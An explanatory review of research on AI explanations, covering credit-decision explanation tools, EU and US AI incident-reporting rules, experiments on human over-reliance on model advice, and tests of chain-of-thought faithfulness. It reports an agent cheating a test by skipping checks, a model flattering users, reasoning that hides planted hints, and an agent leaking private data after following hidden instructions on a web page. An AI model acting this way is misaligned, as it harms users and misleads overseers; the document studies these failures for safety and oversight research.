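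All nine experts saw a SHAP plot of the model's overall behaviour, and eight saw SHAP plots for the individual customer. Six saw a table from DiCE, a method that finds similar customers for whom the model would have decided differently. Four saw output from LORE, which gives one if-then rule for the actual decision and another for the opposite decision.

The overall SHAP plot did worst. The experts found that it added little to understanding the decision and complained that it contained nothing about the customer's own case. Opinions of the individual plots ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". One comment was that an average consumer would probably follow plain text more easily than the plot. In another, an expert reported usually understanding text better than plots.

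A small majority thought that the DiCE table would help a customer contest the decision, which fits the court's suggestion about changed data. Opinion was evenly split on whether the individual SHAP plots would help. One expert pointed out that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". This is true, but they would have to guess what to argue.

The experts' wish for text suggests that prose might work better, but the study did not test this. All the charts came with short descriptions, and none of the experts saw a full prose explanation for comparison. The study also had only nine participants, and only four of them judged LORE. Still, if specialists in this area of law struggled with the plots, most bank customers would probably struggle more.

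The experts also strongly doubted that a customer could use the individual SHAP plots to check whether the decision was lawful and fair. Turning the same numbers into sentences would not solve this, because it adds no evidence. To find out whether a bank discriminates against young applicants, for example, someone has to compare its decisions on many applicants of different ages, which our 27-year-old cannot do from an account of his own refusal.

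### Reporting a serious failure

If a credit model did discriminate unlawfully, the firm that supplied it might have to report a "serious incident" under the AI Act. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the definition. It covers events in which the failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
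- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The supplier has two days to notify the authority of a disruption to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for any other reportable incident.

The definition mostly leaves out near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but did not. California's law on the most advanced models goes further by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Developers normally have 15 days to report, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition.

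The incident rule for high-risk systems raises the same question of timing as Article 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the European Commission consulted on draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 but has not published the final guidance. The Commission has published a template for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The rules for these models began to apply in August 2025.

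Their developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, whose final text the Commission published in July 2025. Incident reports under the code should include the chain of events that led to the incident and a root cause analysis. The analysis should describe the model outputs that contributed to the incident and the factors behind those outputs, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed.

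### Prose, fields and logs

A chain of events describes what happened and in what order, while a root cause analysis has to explain why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent that sends a user's private information to a stranger. The chain of events is that the agent opened a web page containing hidden instructions and followed them.

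Ezell and colleagues divide the causes into three categories. System factors come from how developers built the agent, contextual factors include the malicious page, and "cognitive errors" are faults in how the agent interprets information or chooses an action. In this case, the developers might have failed to filter incoming text, and the agent might have mistaken part of a web page for its user's wishes. The categories are useful because they lead to different repairs. For example, the developers can improve the filter, and whoever runs the agent can block suspicious sites.

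Prose suits some parts of such a report much better than others:

| Part of the report | Best form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date, system, version, type and severity of harm | Fixed fields | The authority can sort and count incidents, and the deadline depends on the type of harm |
| Prompts, actions, tool responses and permissions | Logs | Investigators need the exact record, including details that seemed unimportant at first |
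| Chain of events | Prose that refers to the logs | A reader has to see how one step led to the next |
| Root cause and remaining doubts | Prose | The cause may be a combination of factors, and the evidence may be incomplete |
| Repairs | Prose, with a date and version number | Others need to know what changed and when |

OpenAI's account of a faulty update shows why a drop-down menu would not be enough to report a root cause. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users excessively. As Ezell and colleagues recount, OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may together have caused the flattery. Selecting "training data" from a menu would have recorded neither the combination of changes nor OpenAI's uncertainty about the cause.

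Fields can express some uncertainty. One classification scheme that Sidhu and colleagues describe marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". But any list of categories will become outdated. They note that a scheme based on the technology in use before the current type of language model appeared would now put most incidents under "other". Someone can reclassify these incidents only if the original reports include a proper description as well as the field.

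Logs can contain private information about users, and they rarely record people's part in an incident, such as who approved a change or ignored a warning. They can also miss an incident entirely. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A complaint in ordinary words may therefore be the first evidence that something is wrong.

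Even so, the logs should take priority where they conflict with the narrative, especially if the agent drafted it, because a model can misreport its own work. Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have access to an agent's chain of thought. This can reveal a lot. For example, an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat in a test by skipping some of the checks. But a chain of thought may not accurately record what caused the agent's behaviour.

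### Do fuller descriptions help?

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near harm involving AI, can be used to test one practical benefit of prose. Most of its incidents come from news stories, and several stories may cover the same event, so editors have to link each new report to the right incident by hand.

Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tried to automate this with 3,805 reports on 815 incidents. Their software converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the vector of a report, *a*, with the vector of each incident, *b*:

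$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The value is higher when the two texts are closer in meaning. The software then ranks all the incidents by this value, so an editor only needs to look at the top few.

The title of an incident report may not be enough to show what happened. A robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The headline of one report says that 54 workers received treatment after a "bear repellent discharge" and does not mention a robot. The text below it explains that an automated machine punctured the can.

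Russo and colleagues tested the best of their models on 475 reports:

| Measure | Titles only | Titles and descriptions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct incident in the top three | 77.2% | 98.2% | 21.0 points |
| Correct incident in the top ten | 85.5% | 99.0% | 13.5 points |
| Average score for rank, top three | 0.707 | 0.963 | 0.256 |

For the last measure, a report scores 1 if the correct incident comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and 0 otherwise. Russo and colleagues summarise the gains as 15 to 25 percentage points, which is close to their detailed figures.

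Longer descriptions did not help further. The correct incident was in the top three for 98.9 per cent of reports with descriptions shorter than the median and 97.3 per cent of the others. With about 240 reports in each half, that is roughly three misses against six, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A long news story may also include material unrelated to the incident, such as a company's statement about its general commitment to safety.

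A few informative sentences are therefore probably enough to let others connect a report with earlier reports of the same event, though not enough for a root cause analysis. The software only has to recognise that two texts concern the same warehouse and the same can, which it could do even if both were wrong about why the robot hit the can. Ezell and colleagues point out that contributions to public databases are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, so these databases seldom hold the evidence needed to establish the cause.

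## Do prose explanations help people judge when the model is wrong?

Most people in the preference studies liked narratives better than charts, but a doctor or loan officer also has to decide whether to follow the model's advice, which is sometimes wrong. A useful explanation should make her more likely to accept right advice and to reject wrong advice.

The opposite of over-reliance is under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice. Eliminating either one alone is easy, but reducing one without increasing the other is difficult. A bank could end under-reliance by ordering its loan officers to follow the model every time, or end over-reliance by switching the model off.

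### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose that a decision has only two possible answers, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. Let *p* be the share of the model's advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that people accept, and *r* the share of wrong advice that they reject. Their accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r$$

Suppose a credit model is right 75 per cent of the time, and a loan officer accepts 70 per cent of its right advice and rejects 40 per cent of its wrong advice. She makes the right decision in 62.5 per cent of cases. The bank then adds explanations whose fluency raises her acceptance rate by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong advice. She now accepts 80 per cent of the right advice and rejects only 30 per cent of the wrong advice, so she is right in 67.5 per cent of cases. Her accuracy has risen by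 five points even though she catches fewer of the model's mistakes. If she always accepted the model's advice, she would be right in 75 per cent of cases.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while people get worse at catching errors. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time. If explanations lower the rate at which people reject wrong advice by 7 percentage points, accuracy falls by 2.1 points. If they also raise the rate at which people accept right advice by 3 points, accuracy rises by the same amount. Researchers who compared only the averages would conclude that the explanations had no effect. They need to count decisions on right and wrong advice separately.

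### The X-ray experiment

Kayser and colleagues did count them separately. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mainly from the United Kingdom and Romania, who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers chose the images so that the advice was right 70 per cent of the time, according to the majority of three radiologists.

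Each participant saw 20 images in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a saliency map, advice with a prose explanation, and advice with both. The same image classifier produced all the advice, but the researchers told participants that they were working with a different AI model in each condition, so that a bad experience with one kind of explanation would not affect their opinion of the next. Participants who scored in the top fifth got double pay as an incentive.

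Accuracy across all the images did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with prose alone than with prose and a saliency map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with the map alone. They agreed with the model 67.3 per cent of the time with prose alone, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions.

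Participants gave little sign of noticing the problem. Of the four options, they ranked prose alone best on average (1.85, against 2.05 for the combination), although slightly more people put the combination first (40.0 per cent against 38.9). They also estimated that the model with saliency maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the model with prose, although the two were equally accurate by design. If a hospital chose between these displays by asking its doctors which they preferred, it could easily pick the one that left them most likely to be misled by the model's errors.

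The size of these gaps is less certain than their direction. Some of the effects were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The three radiologists also agreed only moderately with one another, even after the researchers dropped the most disputed images, so some of the "wrong" advice may have been defensible.

### True statements in support of a wrong diagnosis

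When the advice was wrong, the radiologists judged how correct an explanation was by how well the text or map pointed out signs relevant to the suggested diagnosis. An explanation could therefore score well by describing a real shadow at the base of the lung, even if the patient did not have the pneumonia the model suggested.

Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the middle of these scores, which gives four combinations:

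| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | *Revealing*: the model suggests a partly collapsed lung, and the poor explanation helps doctors notice the mistake | *Misleading*: the model suggests bleeding into the air sacs, and the good explanation persuades doctors to agree |
| **Right advice** | *Confusing*: the model correctly suggests that the patient has inhaled food or fluid, but the poor explanation puts doctors off | *Convincing*: the model correctly suggests pneumonia, and the good explanation helps doctors to agree |

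Prose did most harm in the misleading cases, where participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice if they had a prose explanation than if they had none. In the confusing cases, prose did better than saliency maps by 6.6 points and better than the combination by 5.7 points. The likely reason for both results is that people tended to go along with the prose whether or not its content justified this.

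Combining prose with a saliency map was the most useful format when the explanation matched the advice (the revealing and convincing cases). Accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with prose alone and 4.5 points higher than with the map alone. The combination's benefit in these cases remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the explanation did not match the advice, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with saliency maps alone and by 3.9 points with the combination, though the second drop narrowly missed significance.

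A doctor cannot tell in advance which of the four kinds of case she has, because she would need to know already whether the advice was right. A hospital that adds saliency maps to prose should therefore not expect the 6.3-point gain, since it would also get the cases in which the combination does harm. For the hospital to benefit, the model would have to explain its right answers well and its wrong answers badly, which is an odd goal for engineers, who normally try to improve all explanations.

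Still, the saliency map seems to have given participants something to check. Participants who correctly rejected wrong advice found saliency maps more useful when the maps were less correct. Kayser and colleagues saw no such pattern for prose. A bright patch over the patient's shoulder is plainly irrelevant to pneumonia. A false sentence may look much like a true one, because the model learned the style of radiology reports from its training data, including how sure to sound.

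### Used cars, incomes and exam results

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test with a much newer model, GPT-5.1, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, to judge whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the correct answers. Participants saw photographs, technical details and GPT-5.1's verdict, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Half also saw a short prose explanation of the verdict.

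The explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, a statistically significant change. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which was not significant. With these changes, the formula gives a rise in overall accuracy of about 3 points, close to the measured 2.9.

Mishra and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. They found no significant difference between the explanations' effects on acceptance of right and wrong advice. The estimate for wrong advice is also imprecise, because only a quarter of the advice was wrong. The data are compatible with either a moderate fall or a small rise in how often people rejected wrong advice.

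Even the group given the most information was right only 66.9 per cent of the time, and would have done better by accepting every verdict from the model. When participants overruled the model, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations described how the model had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. A buyer who did not know whether high mileage justified a lower price could read that the model had counted it as a reason for one, but had no new way to check whether it was.

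Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the tone of an explanation matters. Half of their 320 participants predicted whether people earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether students would pass a class. Each person made 20 predictions with help from GPT-4o and learned after each one whether it was right. One of four groups saw only GPT-4o's predictions. The other three also saw explanations, which were neutral for one group, somewhat persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third.

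Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The increase was a little smaller, and not quite significant, for somewhat persuasive explanations, and smaller still for extreme ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. Because people followed the model most when its explanations were neutral, asking it to write in a neutral tone is unlikely to prevent over-reliance.

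Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. With explanations, people's acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as their acceptance of right ones, and in some groups more. This explains why people's results did not improve when they followed a fairly accurate model more often. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the other two experiments.

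People who trust an explanation may not look for faults in it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read step-by-step explanations, some of which contained deliberate errors. Those who agreed with the model and trusted it more found fewer of the errors. The correlation does not establish which came first. Trust may have made some readers careless, while others may have kept trusting the model because they had missed the error for another reason.

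### Is a second view of the same case a safeguard?

The X-ray results might suggest that people should always get a second view of the case alongside the prose. Mishra and colleagues tried something similar. Besides the overall verdict, half of their participants saw two further verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details. The researchers hoped people would become more careful when these two disagreed.

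Seeing the two verdicts disagree barely changed how often participants rejected wrong advice. They rejected 46.7 per cent of it, compared with 46.2 per cent among people who could not see the disagreement. When the verdicts agreed, participants took this as confirmation, so their acceptance of right advice rose from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and their rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. But the researchers had chosen the listings so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice.

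The prose and the saliency map in the X-ray experiment also came from one model, so independence cannot be why the second view helped. It more likely helped because a doctor can compare a saliency map with the X-ray underneath it. The car buyers could compare one verdict with another, but neither helped them work out what the car was worth.

### Showing explanations only when trust is low

Another approach is to keep the prose explanations but choose when to show them. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) observed that people's reliance on a model depends on how much they trust it at that moment. The doctors in their study accepted 26 per cent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, but 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. A supporting explanation might therefore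 help doctors who distrust the model but harm the decisions of those who already trust it too much.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. Lay people answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice with its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In most of the experiments, the AI was a simulation that gave right and wrong answers at rates the researchers had set.

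When a participant's trust was below 5, the system added a three- or four-sentence explanation supporting its next answer. Compared with never showing explanations, this reduced under-reliance in those low-trust moments by 13 to 31 per cent, depending on the task, and raised accuracy by 10 to 19 per cent. Over-reliance did not rise enough to cancel the benefit. Showing explanations every time did not bring similar gains, and it made the doctors' decisions worse.

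When trust was above 8, the system instead gave reasons why its own answer might be wrong. For example, it might diagnose bronchitis but add that some symptoms could have a different cause. These counter-explanations reduced over-reliance when trust was high by 10 to 23 per cent, but they too worked less well when everyone saw them all the time.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested both measures together with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions:

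| Outcome | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These figures cover only the problems where the participant's first answer differed from the model's, since people seldom change an answer that matches the model's. Unlike the results for cars and incomes, they show improvement on both kinds of advice. This makes the remedy the most promising of those tested, but it is still far from ordinary use. Each group had only 30 people, or 20 where the participants were doctors.

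The system also relied on people to report their trust after every decision. The researchers tried to infer trust from the record of right and wrong answers, but none of their methods could reliably identify when trust was low or high. Participants learned the correct answer immediately, so their trust could respond to the model's mistakes. But a loan officer may wait years to find out whether an applicant repays, and she never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

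Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Showing explanations selectively would also suit the loan officer better than the applicant, who has a legal right to an explanation however much he trusts the bank.

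### Arguments on both sides, and sources

A simpler remedy is to show everyone arguments both for and against a claim. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true. Some saw a one-sided explanation of the model's verdict. Others saw one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false, and had to choose between them.

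Showing people arguments for both sides helped when the one-sided explanation would have been wrong. When it would have been right, showing both sides lowered their accuracy from 87 to 73 per cent, because the model could also write a convincing argument for the wrong side. Whether to show both sides depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious its errors are. It might make sense for a diagnosis that leads to surgery, but probably not for a price check on a used car.

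Neither kind of explanation did significantly better than giving people only the retrieved passages. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a similar result from a large experiment with language models. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources, and inconsistencies within wrong explanations, were associated with less over-reliance. Sources let people check an answer against something other than the model's own account. Inconsistencies also help careful readers, but better models will probably produce fewer of them.

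Warnings take even less work to add. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) that compared several ways to discourage blind reliance, including a permanent disclaimer and highlighting of the words a model is unsure of. The disclaimer tended to improve people's reliance overall. Some of the alternatives reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions.

### Do the X-ray results apply to current systems?

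The model in the X-ray experiment was small and specialised. Its overall score was 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and it wrote a fixed explanation that doctors could not ask questions about. Current language models are more fluent, can answer follow-up questions and are often more accurate. The 7.3-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how large the effect would be with a current system.

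The direction of the effect has better support. The experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 used different tasks and different kinds of people, and in both, explanations made people follow the model more without making them better at catching its errors. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with models newer than GPT-4o and found them similar in accuracy and style, so they did not expect a new experiment to turn out very differently. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not show the newer explanations to anyone.

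The advantage of adding a saliency map is harder to reproduce with a chatbot. Kayser and colleagues computed their maps from the image classifier itself, but a chatbot that discusses a loan application does not normally provide an equivalent. Asking the chatbot for a second opinion could have the same effect as the matching verdicts on the cars.

Over-reliance is rarer when a model is more accurate, but it is also easier to miss. Suppose that a model is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and that explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether it is right or wrong. The accuracy of their decisions rises by 9 points, but if they used to catch 20 of the 50 errors, they now catch 15. In a hospital, the five additional missed errors could matter more than the improvement in the average.

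It is also unclear whether specialists would do better than the doctors and students in the X-ray experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The review doesn't mention any explanations accompanying the suggestions, so people can evidently over-rely on a model without persuasive prose.

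Many current models write out a chain of thought, which could in principle give readers more chances to spot a mistake. The people interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found this reasoning too long and repetitive, and lost track when the model corrected itself or jumped between steps. To check a step, they searched the web or compared it with what they already knew. One wanted a tool to flag possible errors in the reasoning.

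## Can a reader predict the model from what it says about itself?

In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and appeared in legal databases. Sarkar uses the episode to illustrate the danger of asking a language model about its own output. The model generates new text instead of examining the computation that produced the old text, so the second answer could not verify the first.

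Self-explanations could still be useful even if Sarkar is right about this. He points out that people seldom mention neurons or psychological mechanisms when they explain their own behaviour, yet their explanations usually serve everyday purposes. Suppose a loan officer tells a colleague that she turns down applicants with no savings. If that is true, he can predict her next decision without knowing anything about her brain. We can likewise test a model's explanations by comparing them with what the model does.

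### Planted hints

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model now answers C. The added sentence almost certainly changed the answer, so the model's reasoning is an incomplete explanation if it discusses only electron shells.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 test of this kind by Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their chain of thought did not mention it. Young also reports a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's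 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a long chain of thought may still be incomplete.

Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

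The kind of hint also mattered. One of the six only reordered the answer choices, so Young left it out of this comparison:

| Claim in the added text | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model itself chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag gives this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
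| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models were least likely to acknowledge the hints that Young classes as social pressure. This is worrying for anyone who uses a model as an adviser. If a loan officer writes "I'm inclined to refuse this one" and the model agrees, its reasoning may cite the applicant's savings and leave out the officer's remark. Models may acknowledge helpful hints even less often. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

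The percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test, so a statement such as "this model admits to 70 per cent of hints" means little without those details. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 per cent, almost double Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed in the meantime. Judging the same cases with keyword searches and a panel of three other models raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent.

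The rate also covers only cases in which the hint changed the answer. A model that always said the professor's hint had influenced it, even when it had ignored the hint, would score 100 per cent. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) avoids this problem by also counting false claims that a hint had an effect.

Many users see only a model's final answer, not its reasoning. Young searched both for keywords such as "professor" and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but many of the models may just have kept the final text short because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer. A keyword can also appear in a sentence that dismisses the hint. Either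 way, someone who read only the final answers would usually not know that a hint was involved.

### Omission and unfaithfulness

An explanation that omits a hint could still describe part of what produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since a few sentences have to leave out most of what happens inside a model. With three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought failed the hint test. The researchers then replaced each failed chain of thought with three dots and asked the model to answer again. More than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 per cent did in one. The reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

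When the models had 16 attempts at a question, the chance that at least one chain of thought mentioned the professor came close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention for hints hidden in data tags or in marks beside the correct option.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. However, even a rare mention is likely to turn up over repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so 81 per cent of the time. A doctor or loan officer normally gets one explanation, which would have a 90 per cent chance of leaving the professor out. "Incomplete" may be a fairer description of that explanation than "unfaithful", but the doctor or loan officer still wouldn't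 know what was missing.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports omissions and inconsistencies in models' reasoning even on standard test questions, with no planted hints or other changes meant to mislead the model. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justifies each answer differently. Models trained to think before answering were more faithful, but not entirely so.

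Mayne and colleagues raise a different objection to hint tests, which work only if the model falls for the hint. They expect better models to stop doing so, though the models Young tested still followed between 20.2 and 44.6 per cent of hints on average. Even a perfect score would show only that the model had acknowledged the influences researchers thought of planting. Anthropic wrote in the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

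### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Counterfactual simulation, the test with a second, slightly different heart patient, does not require planting anything. A predictor, either a person or another model, guesses the model's answer for the second patient, first without seeing the explanation and then after seeing it. The researchers then give the model the second patient's details and compare its answer with both guesses. A guess counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, even if that answer is medically wrong.

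Over many pairs of patients, the two sets of guesses give two accuracies. Mayne and colleagues combine them into a measure they call normalized simulatability gain:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Suppose a predictor guesses 70 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30 per cent of the errors. A predictor that improved from 90 to 93 would also have a gain of 0.30, because it removed three of its ten errors. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every guess correct, and a negative gain means the predictor made more errors with the explanations than without them.

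The score is a net figure, so the nine extra correct guesses could come from nine corrected errors, or from 14 corrected errors and five new ones. In the second case, five explanations would have led users to guess wrong where they would otherwise have been right, even though the average improved.

### The results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For most tasks, the second question was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features. Using real records avoided the impossible patients that can result when software changes one feature at a time. Five models acted as predictors, four of them from the 18.

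Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions. The raw improvement was between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, which gives normalized gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. These are some of the results, averaged over the five predictors:

| Model that wrote the explanations | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
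| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored best. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, more capable models showed no clear tendency to explain themselves better.

No explanation could have brought the score to 100 per cent, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always chose Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have reached 77.8 per cent. The explanations reached 35.6 per cent, so most of the shortfall was not due to randomness.

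The gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from some models made predictions worse (Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30.4 per cent).

### How much does the model know about itself?

An explanation might help a predictor simply by discussing the case sensibly. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better for all five model families:

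| Family | Self-explanations | Explanations from other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Self-explanations kept their advantage even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged self-knowledge, meaning information an outside observer could not get from the models' answers.

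The comparison suggests that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model. But their advantage over other models' explanations is only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the other models' explanations achieved 88 to 95 per cent of the gain. Any competent explanation of a heart patient's case will probably mention chest pain and exercise, and most language models probably give weight to both.

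Part of the gain may come simply from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without explanations, they too often expected the answer to change when the question did. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35.4 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18.2 per cent of them with explanations. An explanation that makes the original answer look well supported could reduce this error even if it reveals little about the model's criteria.

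The small remaining advantage could also arise without introspection. A model that gives unusual weight to chest pain may also write about it unusually often, even with no access to its own computation. The other models in the comparison were also explaining their own answers, which were identical to the first model's. They had not studied the first model's behaviour, as an outside observer could.

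In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave the outsider that opportunity. They trained two small models on the same records of one model's behaviour to predict how changes to a prompt would affect that model's answers. A model with privileged knowledge of itself should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither showed this advantage. The models answered yes or no about a proposed change rather than writing an explanation, so the result doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues' finding, but it does make privileged knowledge a less secure explanation of that finding.

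### When the explanation misleads everyone

In some cases all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call this "highly misleading unfaithfulness" and report it for ten of the models. The rate ranged from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B, and was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2. Some of these cases may be due to chance, because each model answered each question only once.

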